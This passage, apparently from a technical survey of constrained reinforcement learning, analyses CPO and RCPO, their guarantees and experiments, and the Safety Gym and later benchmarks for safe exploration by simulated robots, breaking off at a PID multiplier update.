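\text{subject to}\quad & V_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d,\\
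& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta,
\end{aligned}
$$

with one cost line for each limit. $\Pi_\theta$ is the set of policies that the network can represent. $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old action probabilities, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The last line is the trust region.

Suppose the fast-or-slow machine starts by going fast with probability 0.1, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The first update raises the probability to about 0.145 and the second to about 0.197, each as far as the trust region allows. The third stops at 0.25, because going further would exceed the cost limit. This is the best case for CPO, because with only one state, the share of time in each state can't change and the cost estimate is exact.

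### How much excess the guarantee permits

Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper gives the worst case for this update. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the problem above exactly, then

$$V_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This follows from the cost bound and Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trust region of 0.01 and $\varepsilon=1$, the permitted excess is

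$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}400.$$

If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total cost of any policy is at most 100. Every policy therefore easily satisfies the guarantee, even one that incurs the maximum cost at every step.

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995 and cost limits between 0.1 and 10. At that discount factor, the excess is about 5,600 when $\varepsilon=1$. A shorter horizon reduces the excess, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it is still 12.7, which is more than the highest possible total of 10.

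A smaller trust region would make the bound meaningful, but at a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=1$, limiting the excess to 1 requires a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller than 0.01. In practice $\varepsilon$ may be well below 1, since it shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But it is hard to measure because it is a maximum over all states, including those the data barely cover.

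The proposition still shows how the possible error depends on the step size and the horizon. But its bound is far larger than the excess seen in experiments, so it can't explain why CPO stays near its limits there.

### How the code computes an update

A neural network policy has too many parameters for a direct solution. For small steps, Achiam and colleagues replace the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. With $x$ for the change in the network's parameters and a single cost limit, the problem becomes

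$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad e + b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and the cost. The number $e = V_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, which is negative if the policy is feasible. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities.

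This small problem is convex, so classical duality applies to it. If some step satisfies both constraints strictly, which is the Slater condition for this one update, the duality gap is zero. The dual problem is

$$\min_{\kappa>0,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\frac{1}{2\kappa}\,(g-\lambda b)^\top H^{-1}(g-\lambda b) - \lambda e + \kappa\delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost and $\kappa$ the one for the trust region. It has one unknown for each cost limit and one more for the trust region, however large the network is. Its solution gives the step

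$$x = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

For a single cost limit, Achiam and colleagues derive the two multipliers as explicit formulas, so the program doesn't need to search for them.

CPO steps in the direction of the reward gradient minus $\lambda$ times the cost gradient, as a primal-dual method does. But a primal-dual method carries the multiplier $\lambda$ over from one update to the next and adjusts it a little each time, while CPO computes it from scratch at every update. In the fast-or-slow example, $\lambda$ is 0 for the first two updates, when the cost limit doesn't restrict the step, and 6 for the third.

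Even the small problem involves $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. The largest network in the experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so $H$ has about 81 million entries. The code uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates both products by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$, without inverting it.

Sometimes the policy is so far over its limit that no step inside the trust region can bring the estimated cost back. The code then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

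$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

If the fast-or-slow machine starts by going fast with probability 0.5, three recovery steps lower that probability to about 0.43, 0.36 and then 0.29. The fourth update can reach 0.25, so the ordinary problem has a solution again.

Finally, a line search tests each proposed step and shortens it until the estimated cost and the KL divergence satisfy their constraints. This corrects errors from the straight-line and quadratic approximations. It can't detect the ledge problem, because its cost estimate still comes from the old policy's data.

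There are thus three versions of the method, with different guarantees:

| Version | Requirement on each update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised update | the upper bound on the cost stays within the limit | every policy is feasible and the reward never falls, if the first policy is feasible |
| Trust-region update, solved exactly | the estimated cost stays within the limit and the step stays in the trust region | the excess is at most the amount in Proposition 2 |
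| The code | sampled, approximate forms of the same constraints | none |

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as the first policy search method for CMDPs that guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training with any class of policies. Only the penalised update supports that claim, and they did not use it in the experiments. In the abstract, they more carefully claim "near-constraint satisfaction".

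The code depends on good estimates. One setting determines how far ahead an advantage estimate uses observed costs rather than a critic's predictions. Achiam and colleagues had to shorten this range for the cost estimates on the more complex robots, because otherwise the program greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

They also added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. The program learns to predict the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, for example 20, and adds this probability to the cost. CPO then keeps this higher cost within the limit.

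### The Circle and Gather experiments

The experiments used three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. Every policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. The strip has no walls. For the ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 to either side of the centre, so most of the circle is out of bounds. In the Gather task, each apple gives a reward of 10 and each bomb incurs a cost of 1. The point mass had a cost limit of 0.1, or roughly one bomb in ten runs.

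Achiam and colleagues trained all three robots on Circle and the first two on Gather. They compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores the costs, and with a primal-dual method that had the same trust region and line search as CPO. TRPO broke the limits, which confirms that they constrained the tasks.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five cases, and almost exactly at the limit with the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but often overshot or undershot the limit during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until around update 350, when the ant learned to run, and then rose sharply.

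A slow multiplier makes such overshooting likely. Suppose the fast-or-slow machine uses the primal-dual method with a learning rate of 0.01, as in the experiments, and a discount factor of 0.99. The multiplier starts at 0 and rises only after the machine breaks the limit. By the time the multiplier passes 6, about fifteen updates later, the machine goes fast on more than 98% of steps.

One remedy is to start with a high multiplier. With an initial value of 1,000, the point mass stayed within its limits but could earn much less reward.

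A comparison of CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 showed how sensitive results can be to the choice of penalty. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced an ant that pursued reward while incurring very high constraint costs, and a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a trade-off between these extremes without a hand-set penalty.

The published cost curves show the shaped cost, except for the point mass in Gather, where runs last only 15 steps and the researchers did not use shaping. The shaped cost is never below the true cost, so a robot that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. But these curves don't show how much of the true limit each method left unused. In a separate test with the ant, which does show the true cost, CPO slightly exceeded the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the excess.

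The evidence that CPO outperforms the primal-dual method is weaker than it appears from the curves. The researchers tried only two learning rates for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. Another rate, or one chosen separately for each task, might have reduced the overshoot. Achiam calls the comparison "complicated" in his thesis, and his later Safety Gym benchmark showed limits of CPO.

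### Altman's theorem and the network's policies

CPO considers only stationary policies. Achiam and colleagues justify this by citing Altman's result that, under mild conditions, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those that depend on history. But the theorem is about the set of all stationary policies, and CPO searches only $\Pi_\theta$, the policies that one network can represent. The best policy in $\Pi_\theta$ may be much worse than the best stationary policy, so a history-dependent policy might outperform it.

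In the CPO experiments, the program draws each action at random from a bell curve. The network outputs the curve's centre, while the width is a separate parameter that does not depend on the state. Suppose the fast-or-slow machine has a speed dial instead of two buttons, with slow at one end, fast at the other and poor results in between. The best policy puts a quarter of the probability on fast and the rest on slow. No single bell curve comes close to this, because most of its probability lies around its centre.

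The classical theorems on randomisation also imply that with one constraint, an optimal policy needs to randomise in only one state. A policy whose action distribution has the same width in every state can't do this either, because it must randomise everywhere or hardly at all.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) splits each update into two steps. The algorithm first finds the best update among all policies, whether or not the network can represent them. It then projects the result back onto the policies that the network can represent. If the network can't represent the first solution well, the projection can lose reward or break the limit again.

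Proposition 2 holds for any set of policies that contains the current one and does not depend on Altman's theorem, so a restricted network does not weaken the bound on the cost. However, the restriction removes any assurance that the final policy is close to the best possible.

### Reward constrained policy optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, kept the learned multiplier and extended the three-timescale method to deep networks. They wanted to constrain quantities that are not discounted totals, such as a robot's average motor torque over a run or the probability that a rover crashes. A critic can't learn such quantities with the usual recursive updates.

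Their algorithm, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), uses two versions of the cost. The actor and critic work with a discounted penalty, which a critic can learn. The multiplier responds to the actual limited quantity, $J_C$, measured over complete runs. The updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat r_t &= r_t - \lambda_k c_t\\
v_{k+1} &= v_k - \eta_3(k)\,\nabla_v\big(\hat r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1};v_k) - \hat V(s_t;v_k)\big)^2\\
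\theta_{k+1} &= \Gamma_\theta\big[\theta_k + \eta_2(k)\,\nabla_\theta \hat V\big]\\
\lambda_{k+1} &= \Gamma_\lambda\big[\lambda_k + \eta_1(k)\,(J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) - d)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the critic and the actor, and the operators $\Gamma$ keep $\theta$ and the multiplier within bounds. As in Borkar's algorithm, the critic must learn fastest and the multiplier slowest.

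Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. In the proof, the multiplier can grow without bound. It rises as long as the policy breaks the limit, and eventually the penalty outweighs the reward. The actor then reduces the penalty until it reaches a local minimum, which is feasible by assumption.

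For the torque limit, they point out that a policy that applies no torque is feasible and is a local minimum. This is enough only if the learner can reach such a policy from any starting point, and other local minima may exist. For example, a robot might hold a high-torque posture from which every small change of policy increases the torque, although lying down would need none.

On the earlier machine, whose single knob runs from slow through medium to fast, medium might cost 2 and earn 3. Slow still costs 0 and fast costs 1, with a limit of 0.25. Turning the knob down from fast then raises the cost at first and lowers the reward. Fast is therefore a local minimum of the cost even though it breaks the limit, and no multiplier, however high, makes the machine leave it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that if the assumption fails, the constraint only acts as a regularizing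 term, a penalty that discourages costly behaviour without enforcing the limit.

Even when the assumption holds, it guarantees only a feasible policy. The original knob machine, where medium costs 0.5, satisfies the assumption because slow is the only local minimum of the cost. The machine still ends up at slow and earns 4 instead of the possible 5.5. The paper also suggests that the solution of the penalised problem approaches that of the constrained problem as the multiplier increases. This fails in the fast-or-slow example, where any multiplier above 6 makes "always slow" the best policy for the penalised problem.

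The experiments also departed from the conditions of the proof. The critic was supposed to learn faster than the actor, but in the robot tasks its learning rate was 0.00015, half the actor's 0.0003. Both rates were fixed, and the multiplier's rate decayed so slowly that it would fall by only about 0.1% in a million updates. The proof that the critic converges relies on a contraction argument that works when each state has its own entry in a table. The argument doesn't cover a neural network, which changes its estimates for many states at once.

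### Torque limits on six robots

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a small grid where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and shorter routes pass more rocks. With limits of 1% and 50% on the probability of a crash, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that had no critic for the penalty.

They then trained six simulated robots for a million steps each, with a limit of 25% on average torque. The goal was to make the motors last longer. The table compares RCPO with training without a penalty and with the best of three fixed penalties that met the limit:

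| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | RCPO: torque, reward | Best fixed penalty within the limit: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 24%, 72.7 | 2.4%, 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 | 13.6%, 823.5 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,610.7 | 26%, 1,138.5 | 15.7%, 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 24.3%, 606.1 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 |
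| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313.1 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 |

With RCPO, five of the six robots finished below the limit or much closer to it than they did when trained without a penalty. The swimmer and the humanoid kept most of their reward. But Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah finished slightly above the 25% limit, so three of the six final policies were not feasible. Tessler and colleagues describe such results as "near feasible".

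Walker2d is the clearest failure, because training without any penalty already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. The multiplier may have risen earlier in training, when torque was higher, and pushed the policy into a poor local optimum.

The ant finished almost ten percentage points below its limit. At a constrained optimum, the multiplier can be positive only if the cost equals the limit, so either the multiplier had fallen to zero or training had not converged. The ant's result was also very close to the result with a fixed penalty of 0.1.

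The three fixed penalties were 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. For HalfCheetah, torque stayed at 40.8% with a penalty of 0.00001, and the robot earned no reward with a penalty of 0.1. The researchers tried nothing between these two values, and a penalty of 0.001 or 0.01 might have matched RCPO. The comparison supports the claims that a good penalty is hard to guess and that the right value differs between robots, but it doesn't show that RCPO beats a carefully tuned penalty.

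Tessler and colleagues did not test CPO on these tasks because CPO handles discounted totals, not averages or crash probabilities. They suggested combining the two methods. CPO can limit the discounted penalty in RCPO, so a combined method might handle more general limits while keeping the policy closer to them during training.

A limit on average torque also leaves short bursts unrestricted. A robot could run its motors at full power for a quarter of the time, stay idle otherwise, and still meet the 25% limit. To prevent such bursts, *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state, so that the penalty on torque can be high in the states where bursts occur and low elsewhere.

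## Safety Gym and the standard benchmarks, 2019 to 2026

The published results did not show whether CPO or RCPO worked better, because their developers had tested them on different tasks with different kinds of limit. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing every method with the same rewards, costs and cost limit.

### A proposal for a common formalism

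Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, without arguing for any particular algorithm. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. They expected more systems to learn directly in the real world because simulators reproduce some things poorly, such as how people react to a machine. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that constraints are a natural way to do this because safety engineering already works by keeping systems away from hazards.

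OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), uses a self-driving car to illustrate the classical argument for stating a limit instead of fixing a penalty. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine, which is a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

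Ray and colleagues also considered two rival approaches. The first defines an agent as safe if it can undo everything it does, but this also rules out useful irreversible actions, such as sawing a plank to length. The second, multi-objective reinforcement learning, looks for good trade-offs between several goals. It has no standard equivalent of a cost limit, although for most safety requirements, reducing cost below some point brings no useful gain.

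Ray and colleagues note the objection that costs can be as badly specified as rewards, so constraints may only be "moving the alignment problem around", where alignment means making a system behave as its user intends. A hand-written cost function might omit some dangerous behaviour or even encourage it by accident.

They reply, as Achiam later did in his thesis, that programs can learn costs from human judgements and that such costs should carry over to new tasks. They also argue that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s lets the learner search a narrower set of behaviours, so it should need less data.

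They call this a conjecture, and their experiments do not test it, because every cost in Safety Gym is hand-written. The easier constrained Goal tasks illustrate the objection, because each scene contains a fragile vase but hitting it has no cost. A robot that smashes the vase in every run therefore counts as perfectly safe if it avoids the other dangers. This omission is deliberate, but an algorithm would treat an accidental one the same way.

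### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, so even going straight requires coordinating them. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must first learn to walk.

Each robot can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing whichever button is lit, or pushing a box to a series of goals. It earns a bonus for each success and smaller rewards for getting closer. The dangers are of five kinds:

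- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not
- vases, which it should not touch or move
- pillars, which are large and fixed
- buttons other than the lit one
- gremlins, which are objects that move around quickly.

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain no dangers and test whether a robot can learn the task at all. The other 18 have constraints, and level 2 is much more crowded than level 1. The program rearranges the objects at random before every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. In the Circle task of the CPO experiments, by contrast, the safe strip was always in the same place.

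The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a robot may do something unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps on average. Staying inside one hazard for 25 steps adds the same cost as 25 separate collisions with gremlins.

### Measuring safety during training

Ray and colleagues measure the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by its number of steps. If the average cost of a 1,000-step training episode equals the limit of 25, the cost rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025.

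The cost rate includes all costs, even those within the limit, because each unsafe contact carries the same risk whenever it happens. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the rate doesn't measure how steady the training was. A robot that incurs a cost of 50 in every episode of the first half of training and none in the second half has the same cost rate as one that incurs 25 in every episode.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, ranks any policy that meets the cost limit above any policy that breaks it, whatever their rewards. Between two policies that meet the limit, one is better if it has a higher reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

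Ray and colleagues also pointed out that the algorithms they tested have a lower limit on their cost rate. These algorithms discard their data after each update, so they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The researchers therefore considered methods that keep past data or learn a model of the environment especially promising.

### How CPO lost its lead

The experiments compared CPO with four other algorithms. TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later method that is simpler to compute, ignored the costs. The primal-dual methods TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a learned multiplier to these two. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment.

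The table shows averages over the 18 constrained environments, relative to PPO. Violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds 25, divided by the corresponding amount for PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

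In an environment where PPO has a cost of 125 per episode, a violation of 0.593 means a cost of about 84, and a violation of 0.018 means about 27. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either primal-dual method, but by the ranking rule it came last of the three.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's reward and almost met the cost limit. With Doggo, it kept 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian kept none. Doggo learned to run well when there was no cost limit, so these two methods seem to have kept it safe mainly by preventing it from making progress. CPO kept 55% of the reward with Doggo, but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores costs.

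In the 2017 experiments, CPO stayed close to its limits, while the primal-dual method often overshot them. OpenAI described the new result as "overturning a previous result in the field". Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and an author of the new paper, so the reversal can't be attributed to a rival group's careless implementation of CPO.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that the new environments are harder than those of 2017. But the primal-dual methods also rely on approximations, and they roughly met the limit. The likely reason is that they respond differently to a recurring error. Suppose every update leaves the cost per episode 10 higher than predicted. When the measured cost is 35 and the limit is 25, CPO chooses an update predicted to lower the cost by 10, but the error cancels the reduction and the cost stays at 35. A learned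 multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25, so the penalty eventually becomes high enough to bring the cost down despite the error.

Ray and colleagues also left out cost shaping, the safety margin that had removed most of CPO's excess in the 2017 experiments. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best.

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, suggests another reason that CPO exceeded the cost limit in Safety Gym. During training, these algorithms add random noise to the robot's actions so that it explores, and he attributes the excess to keeping this noise constant. When he gradually reduced it to zero in his own experiments, CPO could meet the limit without cost shaping.

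His benchmark has 16 environments, which combine four robots with four tasks. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit in 13 of them. TRPO-Lagrangian again did best, beating all three other constrained methods in 10 environments, but this time mostly because it earned more reward. In Safety Gym, CPO had earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian but had broken the limit.

Gronauer's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, since the tasks also differed, and he chose the best settings for each algorithm in each environment. He found that no single configuration worked well everywhere, and recommended that researchers compare algorithms across a grid of settings. This weakens any ranking based on one configuration, including those of 2017 and 2019.

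### Where the benchmark departs from the theory

Safety Gym scores policies on the problem

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le 25,$$

where an episode has $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $c_t$ is 1 for an unsafe step. This is a finite-horizon CMDP without discounting, but most deep algorithms learn from discounted estimates. Ray and colleagues do not state a discount factor in their paper. Gronauer trains all his algorithms with a discount factor of 0.99 and scores them on undiscounted sums. A later code library, documented in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, has the same default. There the policy update uses the combined advantage

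$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the estimated advantages for reward and cost. The division by $1+\lambda$ keeps the size of the update stable as the multiplier grows. At a multiplier of 9, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9.

Discounted and undiscounted cost totals can differ greatly. Over a 1,000-step episode, a cost of 0.025 per step adds up to the limit of 25, or to about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that is safe for the first 500 steps and in unsafe contact for the remaining 500, at a cost of 1 per step, has a discounted total of only about 0.65, well below 2.5, but an undiscounted total of 500, twenty times the limit.

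A program can avoid this extreme by adjusting the multiplier according to the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, much as RCPO does with average torque. The multiplier then enforces the right limit, but the policy updates still give little weight to costs more than a few hundred steps ahead. If an early move leads the robot into a crowded corner 500 steps later, the resulting cost has a weight of less than 1% in the move's estimated advantage. The classical duality theorems and the bound for CPO assume that the policy update and the limit use the same total cost, so they don't cover this method.

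In finite episodes, the best policy also depends on the time left. A short cut through a hazard may give the robot time to reach another goal, but it isn't worth the cost if the episode is about to end. The observations Ray and colleagues list include motion sensors, compasses and lidar, which detects nearby objects of each kind, but no clock, so the policy can't tell when an episode is about to end. The resulting loss is probably small in episodes of 1,000 steps and larger in Gronauer's shortest tasks, which last 250.

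The robot doesn't observe the full state of its surroundings either, which breaks another condition of the classical theory. One lidar reading shows where a gremlin is but not which way it is moving. Two readings in a row would show its direction, but the policy networks are feedforward and have no memory of earlier readings. A policy with memory might do better.

The experiments also simplify the costs. Safety Gym produces a separate signal for each kind of danger, but the experiments combine these into one cost with one limit. A robot may therefore use up the whole limit of 25 on whichever danger brings the most reward, for example by driving through gremlins and avoiding hazards. The combined cost is also the same whether the robot touches one object or two at once.

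The limit also applies to an average over random layouts. If one layout in ten is so crowded that the robot incurs a cost of 250, and it incurs none in the others, it meets the limit exactly. As in the example with the left and right states, easy starts pay for difficult ones. (A later section deals with limits on single runs.)

Such variation makes the average cost hard to measure. Each update for Point or Car uses 30 episodes. In the example, the average cost of 30 episodes has a standard deviation of about 14, and about 4% of batches contain no crowded layout, so their measured cost is zero. A multiplier that responds to each batch would often move in the wrong direction.

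Random layouts may also explain why Gronauer's policies did reasonably well without randomising. He switched off the noise for the final evaluation, so every policy he scored was deterministic. The fast-or-slow machine has only one state, so a deterministic policy can't reach the optimum there. But a robot that sees a different layout in every episode can follow a deterministic policy that goes fast in a quarter of the layouts and slow in the rest.

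### Newer benchmarks

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built another suite, *safe-control-gym*, to compare reinforcement learning with methods from control engineering. Many of those methods need a model of the system, so the suite gives programs access to the equations of motion. It can also add repeatable disturbances.

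*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym to 72 test suites with robots such as drones and mechanical arms, and compared seven constrained algorithms with TRPO. CPO, its variants and the primal-dual methods had difficulty meeting the cost limit, which was set to zero. CPO and a related method kept much of TRPO's reward but behaved unsafely with complex robots, as CPO had with Doggo. Primal-dual and similar methods were the safest group overall but earned less reward.

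A cost limit of zero makes this outcome more likely. When costs can't be negative, no policy can have a cost strictly below that limit, so the Slater condition fails. A learned multiplier then rises whenever the robot incurs a cost and never falls, because the measured cost is never below the limit. After a long enough run, the penalty can be far larger than the task requires.

Zhao and colleagues also tested methods that correct each action to a nearby one that the program predicts is safe. A version with a linear model of the costs worked well for the drone and the simpler arm but failed for the four-legged ant, whose movements affect the costs in a less regular way.

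Safety Gym became hard to use because it relied on a software interface that lost developer support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it on current software and added robots, camera-based tasks, multi-robot tasks, and velocity tasks, in which a robot earns more reward by moving faster but must respect a speed limit. They also released Safe Policy Optimization, a library of 16 algorithms.

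The developers of another library, described in *OmniSafe* (2023), checked their code against the results in the original papers. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of the library's documentation, gives results on Safety-Gymnasium after 10 million steps with the usual limit of 25. Each cell below shows the average reward, then the average cost:

| Task | TRPO, no limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO with early termination |
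|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal, level 1 | 27.2, 45.9 | 18.5, 23.0 | 20.5, 28.8 | 16.3, 22.1 |
| Point, Goal, level 2 | 25.6, 202.3 | 4.6, 26.0 | 2.5, 40.8 | 8.6, 25.0 |
| Car, Goal, level 1 | 36.6, 55.6 | 27.0, 26.8 | 25.5, 43.3 | 22.1, 18.0 |
| Car, Goal, level 2 | 32.2, 190.7 | 3.7, 40.0 | 3.6, 32.7 | 7.1, 23.4 |
| Car, Button, level 1 | 22.0, 343.2 | −0.4, 37.5 | 0.8, 37.9 | 4.3, 25.0 |

Level 1 of the Goal task is fairly manageable, but at level 2 TRPO-Lagrangian earns only 18% of TRPO's reward with the Point robot and 11% with the Car robot. In the Button task with Car, it earns no reward and still exceeds the limit.

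CPO meets the limit in all six velocity tasks but exceeds it in all eight navigation tasks, which supports the view that it did poorly in 2019 because the tasks were harder. TRPO-Lagrangian also exceeds the limit in six of the eight navigation tasks, but by less than 2 in three of them.

Early termination ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit. It earns the highest reward of any constrained method in all four level 2 tasks. An operator can end a robot's run this way only if stopping is safe, which it usually is for a wheeled robot but not for a drone in flight.

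Definitions of cost also remain inconsistent. Ji and colleagues define it as a discounted sum over an infinite horizon, but OmniSafe lists costs above 900 in the velocity tasks for algorithms without a cost limit. If each step costs at most 1, a sum with a discount factor of 0.99 can't exceed 100, so these must be undiscounted sums.

### Which cost limit?

A cost limit of 25 has been common since 2019, but it is stricter in some tasks than in others. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and, in the March 2026 revision, 2,480 training runs. They first trained PPO with each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and plotted the rewards against the costs.

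The upper edge of such a plot shows the best reward available at each cost, and its slope is the optimal multiplier of the classical theory. The steeper the edge, the more reward the agent loses from a small reduction in the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues found that the slope varies widely between tasks and between limits within one task.

They then compared the ordinary gradient step for adjusting the multiplier during training with PID control, which also reacts to the current violation and to changes in the cost. They used limits of 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for velocity. Neither method was consistently better, and the ranking depended strongly on the limit. A comparison made at a single limit, as in Safety Gym, may therefore give a different result at another.

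In their plots, Spoor and colleagues assume that training with the optimal fixed multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. The classical theory shows that this is wrong, and it is the "scalarization fallacy" again. In the fast-or-slow example, training with a series of fixed multipliers would almost certainly produce only the two extreme policies and miss the optimum between them. Real tasks may have similar gaps, where the plotted curve would only interpolate between distant policies.

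This doesn't affect their main criticism that researchers often choose a limit without knowing how much it restricts the task. In a flat region, even a poor method can meet the limit with little loss of reward. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend a set of strict and lenient limits for each task.

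## Steadier multipliers and repaired trust regions, 2020 to 2026

In Safety Gym, the primal-dual methods came closer to the cost limit than CPO did, but their costs often swung above and below it during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced these swings to the rule that updates the multiplier and borrowed a remedy from control engineering. Other researchers kept CPO's trust region and changed how the update finds a policy inside it.

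### Why a learned multiplier overshoots

The usual multiplier is in effect a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. By then the penalty is too high, and it falls only while the cost is below the limit.

In the fast-or-slow example the swings never die out. Suppose the policy follows the gradient of the Lagrangian with learning rate $\eta$, and the multiplier has learning rate $K_I$. For very small steps, the probability $p$ of going fast and the multiplier obey

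$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,(6-\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K_I\,(p-0.25), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -\eta K_I\,(p-0.25).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. If a machine starts with the right multiplier, 6, but goes fast with probability 0.35, that probability will swing between 0.35 and 0.15 forever. The machine's average cost over time meets the limit, but the cost of the last iterate may not, as the next section discusses.

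For a general problem, Stooke and colleagues start from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the friction comes from the curvature of the Lagrangian. If the Lagrangian curves the right way in every direction, the swings shrink and the policy settles at the limit. The fast-or-slow example has no friction because reward and cost are both straight lines in $p$, so the Lagrangian has no curvature. A neural network's Lagrangian may curve the wrong way in some directions, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* attributes the instability of primal-dual methods to this non-convexity.

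### The PID update

A PID controller, the most common kind in industry, combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Let $C_k$ be the measured cost per episode at update $k$. The rule is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_k &= C_k - d\\
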